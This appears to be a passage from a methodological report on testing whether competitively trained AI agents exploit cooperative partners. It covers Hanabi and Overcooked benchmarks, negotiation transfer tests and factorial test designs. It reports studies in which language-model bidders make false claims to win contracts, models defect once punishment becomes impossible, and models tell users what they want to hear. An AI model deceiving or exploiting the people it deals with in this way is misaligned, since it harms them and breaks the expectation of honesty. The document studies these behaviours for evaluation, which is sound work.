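A human proxy is a program that imitates human players. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a public website. They first trained networks to predict the human moves. These imitators copied people well but fell apart in unfamiliar positions, and in the three-player game teams of them lost all their lives 71% of the time. The team therefore trained them further by self-play, minimising

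(1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × distance from the imitator's choices

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the proxy must stick to human habits. The share of three-player games in which the proxies lost all their lives was 0.27%. The two-player proxies still chose the same move as the human 63% of the time, a few points less often than the pure imitators.

Entrants register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games through an online interface, so they can't train on the proxies. A game with three mistakes scores 0 here, whereas Hu and colleagues let players keep their points, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. These are some of the first two-player results:

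| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning, which did best, uses no human data. It builds an agent's interpretation of its partner's moves in fixed stages, which leaves less room for private codes. Other-Play's median is well above its mean because the agent usually coordinated well but sometimes failed completely.

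The language model DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its score when the prompt explained the human players' conventions, though it played only 100 games with each prompt. Some of its difficulty therefore came from not knowing its partner's conventions. A competitively trained agent could score poorly for the same reason, because all the human games came from players who follow one family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues had also not yet tested the proxies in live games with people.

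### Practice in many kitchens

An agent can also fail because the task is new to it, even if it can work with new partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play in a vast range of randomly generated Overcooked kitchens. They compared these agents with others trained in one kitchen using methods designed to prepare them for new partners. Agents trained with two of these methods, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, scored zero when tested in 100 new kitchens.

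The agents trained in many kitchens also coordinated better with strangers in five standard kitchens that the experimenters had kept out of training. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise improved play with new partners, including people, by varying the training environment.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two kitchens. E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens, earned the most points with people. But people preferred the agents that had trained in many kitchens, rating them more adaptable and less frustrating, and bumped into them less often. A team can score well even when one player makes the other do all the adapting, so a test for exploitation should also record who gives way.

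### Seventeen language models at Hanabi

Language models can play these games without further training, which makes them easier to test. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, play Hanabi in teams of copies of one model. Each model played 40 games, ten at each team size from two to five. One prompt gave only the state of the game, and another added strategy advice and a list of what each card could still be. The strongest models also played with a third prompt that made them keep their own notes from turn to turn.

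Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13, even with the bare prompt, while the others generally scored below 10. The best models averaged 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. The richer prompt raised the scores of most reasoning models but lowered those of nearly all the others. When the models had to keep their own notes, o3 lost about 1.2 points, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in this benchmark's two-player games but 6 in an earlier benchmark with a different prompt. A tester should therefore give the competitive model and its comparison models the same prompt, then repeat the test with a different one.

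Ramesh and colleagues tried only one pairing of different models. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Scores did not collapse as they had for Hu and colleagues, perhaps because both models had learned from similar human writing and so had fewer private codes.

The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ratings of Hanabi moves. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points with the richer prompt. It also improved at a different cooperative game, in which ten copies of the model each propose a number and the sum must match a hidden target. It won 73% of 200 games, up from 61%. The model also got better at following instructions and keeping track of long texts, so these gains may not mean that it became more cooperative.

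### What the score can and cannot show

Hanabi players share one payoff, so a purely selfish agent and a generous one should both try to get 25 points. Only an agent willing to lower its own score to lower its partner's would want to fail.

A low score therefore usually has an innocent explanation, and the pattern of scores helps to identify it:

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Poor with its own copies and with strangers | It lacks the skill to play the game |
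| Good with copies, poor with strangers until told their conventions | It relies on private conventions |
| Good with copies, poor with strangers even when told | It models unfamiliar partners badly |
| Good with both | It is competent, and may be kind or selfish |

Competitive training can cause any of these problems without making an agent hostile. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing which Overcooked kitchens an agent should practise in. The first, borrowed from methods for zero-sum games, favours kitchens where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the second favours those where the team earns least. Agents trained in the first way did worse with a human proxy in all five test kitchens, although both groups had trained only to cooperate.

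A high score isn't evidence of good intentions either. To do well in Hanabi, an agent has to work out what its partner believes and how the partner will react to a message. Ramesh and colleagues call this ability a "double-edged sword" because an agent could also use it to manipulate others. Jha and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether training across many environments could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

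A coordination benchmark is most useful as a competence check before the tester looks for exploitation in mixed-motive games. The tested agent and its comparison agents should play a common-interest game with the same held-out partners, and the tester should decide in advance how far below the comparison agents the tested agent may score. If it scores lower than that, high co-player losses in a later bargaining game may result from a lack of skill rather than exploitation. If it passes, that explanation is much less plausible.

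The check works best when the common-interest game resembles the bargaining game, since skill at Hanabi doesn't guarantee skill even at Yokai. For Trust-and-Split, the tester could keep the hands, coins and messages but pay each player the sum of both players' points. The pair would then do best by giving every coin to the player with the winning hand, which requires them to exchange information honestly and claim coins sensibly. An agent that does this with strangers but claims everything when the payoffs are separate evidently knows how to share.

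The agent must also recognize that the payoff is shared. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard benchmarks assume both players know exactly what game they are in, and know that the other knows. An agent trained on thousands of contests may mistake a shared task for another contest. If the agent is a language model, the tester can check this by asking it to state the payoffs before it plays. A network with no input for the payoff rule will play exactly as before when the rule changes, so its score would not show whether it can cooperate.

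A specialist such as AlphaStar can't play Hanabi without retraining, which might change the tendencies under study. A tester who retrains it should give every comparison agent the same extra training and save a copy of the original agent for the exploitation tests.

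## Moving the agent into cooperative and mixed-motive tasks

An agent that coordinates well with strangers may still take from them when each side has its own payoff. A transfer test checks for this by moving the frozen agent from the contests it trained on to tasks where both sides can do well. Most of the many experiments of this kind found that something learned in competition carried over, usually a skill such as planning ahead or following the rules of a game. Few experimenters measured what happened to the partner.

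### One game, three sets of payoffs

A transfer test is easiest to interpret when only the payoffs change. The negotiation game Deal or No Deal allows this. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, which each of them values differently and privately. They exchange messages, then each submits a private proposal stating which items it will take. If the two proposals don't add up to exactly the items available, both players get nothing. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied the objective by paying each player

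reward = X + λY

where X is the value of the player's own items and Y is the value of the partner's. Setting λ to 1 makes a common-interest game, 0 a mixed-motive game and −1 a zero-sum game. The formula has the same form as the earlier model of selfishness and ill will, but here the experimenter sets the weight, whereas w described the agent's choices.

Suppose the players are choosing between two ways of dividing the items:

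| Division | Agent's items | Partner's items | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 13 | 6 | −1 |

An agent that trained with λ = −1 should have learned to push for A. If the tester then sets λ to 1 and tells the agent, the agent should switch to B. An agent that still pushes for A gets items worth 2 points more than a comparison agent that accepts B, but its partner loses 5 points, so the pair loses 3. The tester should calculate all three figures from the items, because λ changes what the rewards measure.

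The combination of own return and co-player loss suggests what has transferred:

| Result relative to the comparison agent | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Agent gains, partner is no worse off | Skill has transferred |
| Agent gains, partner is worse off | Exploitation has transferred |
| Agent loses, partner is worse off | Clumsiness, fear of being exploited, or ill will |
| No difference for either | Nothing has transferred, or the task gave it no chance to show |

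The joint return also measures how wasteful the behaviour is. A count of cooperative moves can't replace these scores. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Players could also pay to punish one another. Letting them signal their intentions raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that promised to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

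The tester should keep the message format, items and turn order from training, since an unfamiliar format can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its partner. But familiar wording can also drive the behaviour. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the two options were named Cooperate and Defect. Renaming them Circle and Square produced erratic, mixed play in all four models. The test is therefore worth running twice, once with the wording from training and once with neutral names.

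The new task should also include a point at which the agent can take from others without being punished. Affonso found that the newest Google models in his sample cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected when punishment became impossible. He also found that models' strategic behavior changes unpredictably between versions, so the comparison agent has to come from the same model version as the tested agent.

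### What each objective taught

Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that the public could fine-tune, separately on each of the three objectives. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against its own copy, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the dialogues that had earned above-average rewards. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. The best average scores were:

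| Objective | With its own copy, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive (λ = 0) | 0.4, 5.8 | 0.8, 4.9 |
| Common-interest (λ = 1) | 0.7, 12.1 | 4.6, 11.6 |

Although training rewarded the model only for its own points, the improvement came almost entirely from reaching agreement more often. In mixed-motive games with people, the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Among those that did, the correlation between rounds of training and the model's score was −0.04, so the model had not become a better bargainer. It had not become more dishonest either. GPT-4 checked dialogues between copies of the model for false claims about values, impossible proposals and broken agreements, and the share of messages with such faults fell from 27% to 6%.

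In the zero-sum version, the model learned to submit a proposal listing what its opponent should get instead of what it should get itself. Suppose there are three books and the players agree that the model will take two. If the other player is a copy of the model, the two write 1 and 2, which add up to three, so the deal goes through. But a person would write 1 for their own share and the model would also write 1 for the person's share, leaving a book unclaimed, and both would get nothing. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

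Compared with either of the other two models, the zero-sum model would cause a large co-player loss. This would not be exploitation, because the model would also get nothing itself and the loss would come from a private convention. The tester should report the share of games without a deal separately, to show how much of the loss comes from failed deals. Looking at completed deals alone is only a partial solution, because a person may walk away from exactly the deals in which the model demands too much.

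Liao and colleagues tested each model only on the objective it was trained on. With three objectives, that leaves six of the nine combinations of training and test objective untested, including the ones that matter most here. The model trained at λ = −1 should negotiate at λ = 0 and λ = 1 with the same partners as its cooperative twin, the model trained at λ = 1. Both should first learn to fill in proposals correctly, or the inverted convention will spoil the comparison.

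### Skills from zero-sum games

Competition can teach skills that don't involve exploiting anyone. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports an early attempt to measure how such skills transfer. The simulated agents played team hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away.

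Baker and colleagues moved these agents to five new tasks that used the same objects, observations and actions. The agents did slightly better than both agents with no earlier training and agents that had trained by exploring at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents that had trained by exploring at remembering where boxes had gone. They learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than agents with no earlier training, though they reached the same score, even though the hiders had practised building shelters. The researchers think the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the scene but couldn't easily reuse whole skills.

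These tests could not have detected exploitation because the new tasks gave the agents no partner to exploit. The experimenters also replaced the final layer of each network, and in all but the memory task they then trained the agent further, which could have changed its tendencies.

Language models can attempt new tasks without retraining. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5. Self-play on poker alone raised it to 43.4, while imitating 25,000 expert games raised it to 39.7. The training may have helped because poker and mathematics call for similar reasoning. In its transcripts for both, the model weighed expected values and worked through cases one by one.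 Some of the gain may also reflect how little post-training the base model had received, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points.

The experiment also revealed a way in which competitive training can break a model. One network plays both sides, and a side may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average b of the return for each role in each game, and used the difference between the actual return R and that average as the learning signal:

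b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here α sets how slowly the average changes. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 steps and produced empty reasoning sections. A model broken in this way plays carelessly, which can also look like hostility.

### MARSHAL: three specialists and a generalist

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game to this kind of training in *MARSHAL*, so their results allow a direct comparison. They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-4B by self-play for 200 steps. One specialist learned tic-tac-toe, another Kuhn poker, and a third Mini Hanabi, a two-colour, two-rank version of the cooperative card game. A generalist learned all three. Besides the game's reward, each model received a small bonus for a correctly formatted move, a penalty of 10 for an invalid one, and an incentive to keep its reasoning short.

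The training games each had a harder relative that the models had never played: Connect Four for tic-tac-toe, Leduc Hold'em for Kuhn poker, and Simple Hanabi, with three colours, for Mini Hanabi. In the competitive games, the opponents were search programs or near-optimal poker policies. In Hanabi, each model played with its own copy. The Hanabi results include a further model that trained on both competitive games:

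| Model | Mini Hanabi (maximum 4) | Simple Hanabi (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| Poker specialist | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Trained on both competitive games | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Hanabi specialist | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| Generalist | 2.17 | 2.21 |

The tic-tac-toe specialist improved about 80% as much as the Hanabi specialist in both versions of Hanabi, though it had never trained on a cooperative game. But much of this improvement came from the incentive to be brief. When Yuan and colleagues trained a tic-tac-toe specialist without that incentive, it played tic-tac-toe about as well as before but scored only 1.53 in Mini Hanabi. It lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games by writing overlong replies, up from 9.6%. More than half of the gain on Mini Hanabi therefore depended on the model learning to stop writing in time.

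The model trained on both competitive games did worse at Hanabi than the original model, which is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues attribute its low scores to the lack of cooperative training, but the two competitive specialists also had none, and they improved a great deal. Either training on the two games together causes interference, or separate training runs give very different results. Training each model with several seeds would settle which.

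### Does the table show distinct skills?

The team also placed the models in two systems in which several language-model agents work on the same problem. In MAD, short for multi-agent debate, agents argue for opposing answers. In AutoGen, an assistant and a partner work on the answer together. The score in each case is the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over seven tests of mathematics and science:

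| Model | Working alone | Debating (MAD) | Collaborating (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Poker specialist | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi specialist | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| Generalist | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training produces distinct skills for competition and for collaboration. This fits the debating scores, where both competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist, but not the collaborating scores, where the poker and Hanabi specialists tie at 81.54. If cooperative training taught a distinct skill that collaboration needs, a model trained only by playing poker against itself should have scored lower.

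The best evidence for their conclusion is again the model trained on both competitive games. It scored 75.24 in debate, close to the generalist, but its 80.34 in collaboration was 1.81 points below the generalist. However, that score was also 1.20 points below the specialist trained on poker alone, so the lack of cooperative training can't be the whole explanation.

The differences also rest on very few questions, so they could easily be chance. Of the seven tests, AIME has only 30 problems and AMC has 40. One more correct answer on AIME raises the overall average by almost half a point. Two AIME problems and one AMC problem account for 1.31 points of the generalist's 1.81-point lead in collaboration.

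Even a clear difference would not show how the models treat their partners, because all the agents in these systems work towards a correct answer and none has a payoff to lose. The most relevant finding comes from an analysis of failures in debates on hard science questions. The generalist had 11.5 percentage points fewer teamwork failures than the original model, mainly because it was less likely to drift off task or ignore the other agents. Since the generalist had trained on both kinds of game, this doesn't show which kind helped.

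A tester also has to allow for the roles that such systems assign. In one debate, the tic-tac-toe specialist reasoned that it was on the negative side and should therefore find an alternative answer and convince the judge. The system had told it to take that side, which could explain why its reasoning looks combative. Comparing it with the original model in the same role would show how much of the combativeness came from training.

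### The poker specialist that lost everything else

Yuan and colleagues also trained specialists against a fixed opponent instead of their own copies. The poker specialist trained this way scored zero on every game except Kuhn poker. The scores were on a scale that sets the worst result anyone obtained to zero, so the raw returns are more informative:

| Task | Before training | Poker, self-play | Poker, fixed opponent |
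|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, moving first | −0.148 | −0.107 | −0.114 |
| Tic-tac-toe, moving first | 0.403 | 0.397 | −1.000 |
| Connect Four, moving first | −0.462 | −0.448 | −1.000 |
| Leduc Hold'em, moving first | −0.629 | −0.460 | −1.124 |
| Mini Hanabi | 1.200 | 1.799 | 0.000 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 87.6% | 87.8% | 86.2% |

The tic-tac-toe and Connect Four rows use the weaker of two search programs as the opponent. The model lost all 1,000 games of tic-tac-toe, for an average of −1.000, though even a player choosing legal squares at random should sometimes get a draw. The most likely explanation is that it kept giving invalid replies, since the instructions for each game warn that a wrongly formatted reply loses at once. Yuan and colleagues instead call the result a strategic mode collapse, meaning that the model could play only one strategy. In Leduc Hold'em, the model lost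 about one chip per game, the amount each player stakes before the first move, as we would expect if it forfeited or folded almost immediately.

The model still solved mathematics problems nearly as well as before, so it was not broken in general. It may have answered every game with "pass" or "bet", the two moves in Kuhn poker. That would be a context-bound habit of wording, and it would not show whether the model would exploit a partner. The tester can check for this by reading the replies and counting the invalid ones. If there are many, the tester can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the legal moves and play the most likely one. If the model then plays normally, it had only lost the ability to state its moves.

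The experiment would have been a poor test of exploitation even without this problem. The fixed opponent was an equilibrium policy, which no player can exploit, so it had no weakness for the specialist to learn from.

The tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a fixed opponent is a better example of a context-bound strategy. Its opponent was a search program that tried out 100 continuations before each move. The team also tested it against the same program with 1,000:

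| Tic-tac-toe model | Moving first, weaker program | Moving first, stronger program | Moving second, weaker program | Moving second, stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.403 | −0.374 | −0.629 | −0.687 |
| Self-play | 0.506 | −0.278 | −0.358 | −0.379 |
| Fixed opponent | 0.760 | −0.378 | −0.161 | −0.162 |

When it moved first, this specialist nearly doubled its return against the program it had trained with but did no better than the original model against the stronger one. That looks like a trick that works only against its training opponent. When it moved second, it improved by about half a point against both programs, so its defensive play was more general. Averaging over the two roles would have hidden this difference. In Simple Hanabi, the specialist scored 0.73, slightly below the original model.

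### Deception carried from one bid to nine others

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a more direct claim about whether exploitation transfers. In their Bidding Arena, two language-model agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A separate GPT-4o auditor compares their statements with the private facts and counts the false ones.

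After five rounds, the bidder reflected on the session and rewrote its strategy once. The experimenters gave it neutral instructions, advised it to stay honest, or encouraged it to deceive. They then tested strategies written for one scenario in nine others. Without any rewriting, agents won 11% to 22% of the contracts in those nine scenarios. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-Max won all nine with strategies from the deceptive condition, while Qwen3-Max won six (67%) with a strategy from the honest condition. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a "meta-skill" that generalises better than honesty.

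A win rate doesn't show whether the agent exploits clients, because it records only whether the client chose the bidder, and an agent could win more contracts by writing more persuasively. The experimenters measured false statements elsewhere in the study but reported only wins in the comparison across the nine new scenarios. They also didn't measure the client's co-player loss, although the private facts show whether the winner could have delivered on time and within budget.

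All ten scenarios were also the same kind of contest, in which one bidder's win is the other's loss and the client can't check anything. Lying helps a bidder win in each of them, so an agent skilled at finding the best response and an agent disposed to deceive would behave alike. The model hadn't changed either, because the strategy was text in its prompt. In the deceptive condition, the experimenters had told the agent that ethics came second to victory. Success in nine more scenarios shows that the model could follow such a strategy in them.

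The agents were also deceptive from the start. Before they rewrote anything, and without explicit permission to lie, at least 84% of their sessions contained a false statement. Afterwards, 90% to 98% did. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained a falsehood rose more clearly, from 64% to 78%. The experiment therefore shows that deception intensified under neutral instructions, but not that it emerged in agents that had been honest.

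The honest condition is a weak baseline for the same reason. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Kimi-K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session after being advised to stay honest, compared with about 3.7 after neutral instructions. Ying and colleagues interpret this as more intense rhetoric, but they define the figure as the number of distinct deceptive claims. The scenarios may therefore compare two deceptive strategies, one of which concentrates its false claims in fewer turns.

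The low starting win rates are another reason for doubt. In the single-round version with all 50 scenarios, no model won more than 12% of contracts as either bidder, although the client's instructions require it to name a winner. Whatever kept those rates low may also have made the later improvement look larger.

A fairer test would keep the bidding format but put the two agents on the same side. They would submit a joint bid and share the fee, and each would have private information that the other needs to plan the work. An agent that had only learned to win contracts should tell its partner the truth, while one that had learned to deceive more generally might still misstate its costs. The experimenters should remove the advice to win by any means. They should also train the behaviour into the weights if they want to claim that the agent itself has changed.

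### Cooperation can transfer too

If training on one game can make an agent cooperate in a very different one, a tendency to exploit might carry over too. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Teammates discuss their choice and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both choose black and loses 3 if both choose red. If the teams choose differently, the one that chose red gains 6 and the one that chose black loses 6. The training data consisted of cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2.

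The experimenters then moved the model, without further training, to Sugarscape, where 100 agents live on a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Half use up mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they have to trade, and either side can break a deal. The experimenters instructed all the agents to behave as exploiters.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades | 21.6% | 91.5% |
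| Agents that avoided starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

This is good evidence that training's effects can carry over to a game with different rules, even against contrary instructions. But each population contained only one kind of agent, so the table shows that trained agents do well with one another, which could partly reflect shared conventions. Placing a few trained agents among many original ones would show how they treat strangers, and placing a few original agents among many trained ones would show whether strangers exploit the trained agents.

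In one experiment, trained agents with altruistic instructions completed 76% to 83% of their trades with original agents that had neutral instructions, while the original agents completed 30% to 38% of trades among themselves. The two groups differed in both training and instructions, so the result doesn't separate their effects. A completed trade may also be unfair, so the tester would need to record what each side gained.

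Hsing and colleagues included one of the comparison agents that a sound test needs, a copy of the model trained with the same method on general reasoning problems. A team of five such copies cooperated in 31% of rounds of the Red-Black Game, compared with 95.6% for a team trained on cooperative arguments and 24.8% for the original model. The content of the training therefore mattered more than the amount. They ran this control only in the Red-Black Game, so it doesn't rule out that any further training would have improved trade in Sugarscape.

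The team also trained a model on arguments for defection. One such agent among original Llama-3.1-8B teammates cut cooperation from 62% to 13%. Moving that agent to Sugarscape with neutral instructions, alongside the cooperative agent and the one trained on reasoning, would come close to testing whether an agent trained by competition exploits others outside its training games.

### Defection without exploitation

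Madmoun and Lahlou studied how experience of defection affects language models in a later game where cooperation can benefit them. The models first played two short versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a three-round public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the records and wrote strategic lessons, which the experimenters added to the players' prompts. The final game was a ten-round public goods game with punishment.

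| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All the earlier games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All the earlier games, in the planned order | 153.6 |
| All the earlier games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full sequence cut payoffs by 27.4%. With about 30 trials in each condition, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The lessons seem to have caused the drop, because players given bland advice instead, such as to consider one's options carefully, did better than players with no preparation. It isn't clear why players with bland advice did better than unprepared ones.

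Madmoun and Lahlou call the effect "learned pessimism". They found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full sequence, and in fewer than 5% of cases with neutral lessons. One agent decided to defect from the first round so that it wouldn't be the only one to cooperate. The lesson was right for a three-round prisoner's dilemma but wrong for a longer game with punishment. As in *Evolving Deception*, the lesson was text in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that training on the same games would change a model's weights similarly. Madmoun and Lahlou also note that they didn't try starting with cooperative games or using lessons written by people.

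The average player ended up poorer, so this was not exploitation either. An agent that expects betrayal will withhold cooperation from a partner who would have cooperated, and the partner's loss may look the same as if the agent had been greedy. Competitive training could easily teach an agent to expect betrayal, because every opponent in a zero-sum game is trying to beat it.

An agent may defect in a prisoner's dilemma to avoid being betrayed or to get the larger payoff. The tester can separate these motives by having the agent play only once, after seeing that its partner has cooperated and can't change its move. An agent that only wanted to avoid betrayal can now cooperate safely, while one that wants the larger payoff will still defect.

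## Changing one feature of the situation at a time

Most transfer tests change the payoffs, the partner and the wording all at once, so if the agent stops exploiting, the tester can't tell which change was responsible. To find out what triggers exploitation, the tester needs to build situations that differ in known ways. For example, letting the agent see that its partner has already cooperated removes the risk of betrayal and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

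Five features are worth varying for a language-model agent:

| Feature | First version | Second version | If exploitation drops in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Taking earns the agent more | Sharing earns it more | The agent follows the payoffs |
| Co-player | Can't retaliate | Copies the agent's last move | The agent takes only when taking is safe |
| Wording | Terms from training, such as "opponent" | Neutral terms | Familiar words set it off |
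| Stated purpose | A contest | A joint project | It follows the purpose it was given |
| Belief about the judge | The judge rewards points | The judge rewards fair shares | It plays to whoever is scoring |

Changing one of the five features at a time from a fixed starting point takes six situations, but it can miss a trigger that has two parts. Suppose an agent exploits its partner only when the wording is familiar and the partner can't retaliate. If the starting point has neutral wording and a partner that can retaliate, no single change makes the agent exploit its partner, and it passes all six tests. A crossed design tests all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It still isolates each feature, because the 32 situations form 16 pairs that differ only in that feature.

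Testing half of the 32 situations is often enough. The tester scores the first version of each feature as +1 and the second as −1, multiplies the five scores for each situation, and keeps the 16 situations whose product is +1. The tester can still separate the effects of single features and of pairs of features, as long as effects that depend on three or more features together are negligible.

### Two agents with the same average

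Suppose a tester varies only two features: whether the prompt calls the task a match or a joint project, and whether the partner can retaliate. The invented figures below give the share of games in which each agent overclaims at its partner's expense, judged by a rule the tester set in advance. An agent's excess is its share minus the comparison agent's.

| Situation | Comparison agent | Agent A | Agent B | A's excess | B's excess |
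|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, no retaliation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Match, retaliation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Joint project, no retaliation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Joint project, retaliation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Agents A and B have the same average rate of exploitation, but they respond differently to the changes. Calling the task a match raises A's rate by 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the comparison agent, and A behaves exactly like the comparison agent on joint projects. A has a context-bound strategy, which the word "match" seems to trigger. B's rate is higher than the comparison agent's, but both features change it by the same amount, as we would expect of a transferable disposition.

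Splitting the variance puts a number on this difference. The usual model, which *Machine individuality* (2026) applies to language models' ratings of words, treats each result as a sum:

result = overall average + agent effect + situation effect + interaction + noise

The interaction is whatever remains in a cell after adding the overall average, the agent's general tendency and the situation's general tendency. For A and the comparison agent, the overall average is 0.30, A's effect is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, and the first situation's effect is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. These add up to 0.75, but A's rate there is 0.9, so the interaction is 0.15. Squaring each kind of effect and adding over the eight cells gives:

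| Source of variation | A and the comparison agent | B and the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Situation | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Both columns have the same averages, so they have the same agent term. The interaction is as large as the agent term for A and zero for B.

The result depends somewhat on the scale. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the odds of exploitation by 6, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies them by 3.5, so B's excess is even in percentage points but not in odds. Rates near 0 or 1 also leave little room for an effect to show. It is safer to calculate the split on both scales and to distrust an interaction that appears on only one.

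Large interactions are common in real models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on whether they tell users what the users want to hear. Splitting the same questions into parts and giving these to several copies of the model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging the two gives a rise of only 1 point, which would make the change look unimportant.

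### More situations or more runs?

A tester with a fixed budget can run a few situations many times or many situations a few times. If S is the number of situations and R the number of runs that each agent gets in each one, then:

variance of the average excess = V_interaction/S + V_noise/(S × R)

V_interaction is how much the true excess varies between situations, and V_noise is how much a single run varies by chance. Extra runs shrink only the second term. If the excess varies as much as A's does (a variance of 0.12) and the noise is as large as it can be for yes-or-no outcomes (0.5 for the difference between two agents), the standard errors are:

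| Situations | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.065 |

Doubling the number of runs in the same four situations barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 400 runs over 40 situations cuts it by almost two thirds, though someone has to write the other 36. This applies when the tester wants to draw conclusions about situations outside the test. If the conclusions are only about the original four, more runs would be enough.

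Hung (2026) found the same pattern in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a study of what language models prefer. Hung asked each of eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, using five kinds of question and repeating each kind five times. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, the models' rankings of the outcomes scored 0.348. By Hung's calculation, doubling the repeats would raise this to 0.378, and doubling the kinds of question would raise it to 0.516. The exact figures are uncertain because the calculation excluded three models that gave too few usable answers. New situations also have to differ enough from the existing ones to add information. Two of Hung's five kinds of question gave results that correlated at 0.99, so the second added almost nothing.

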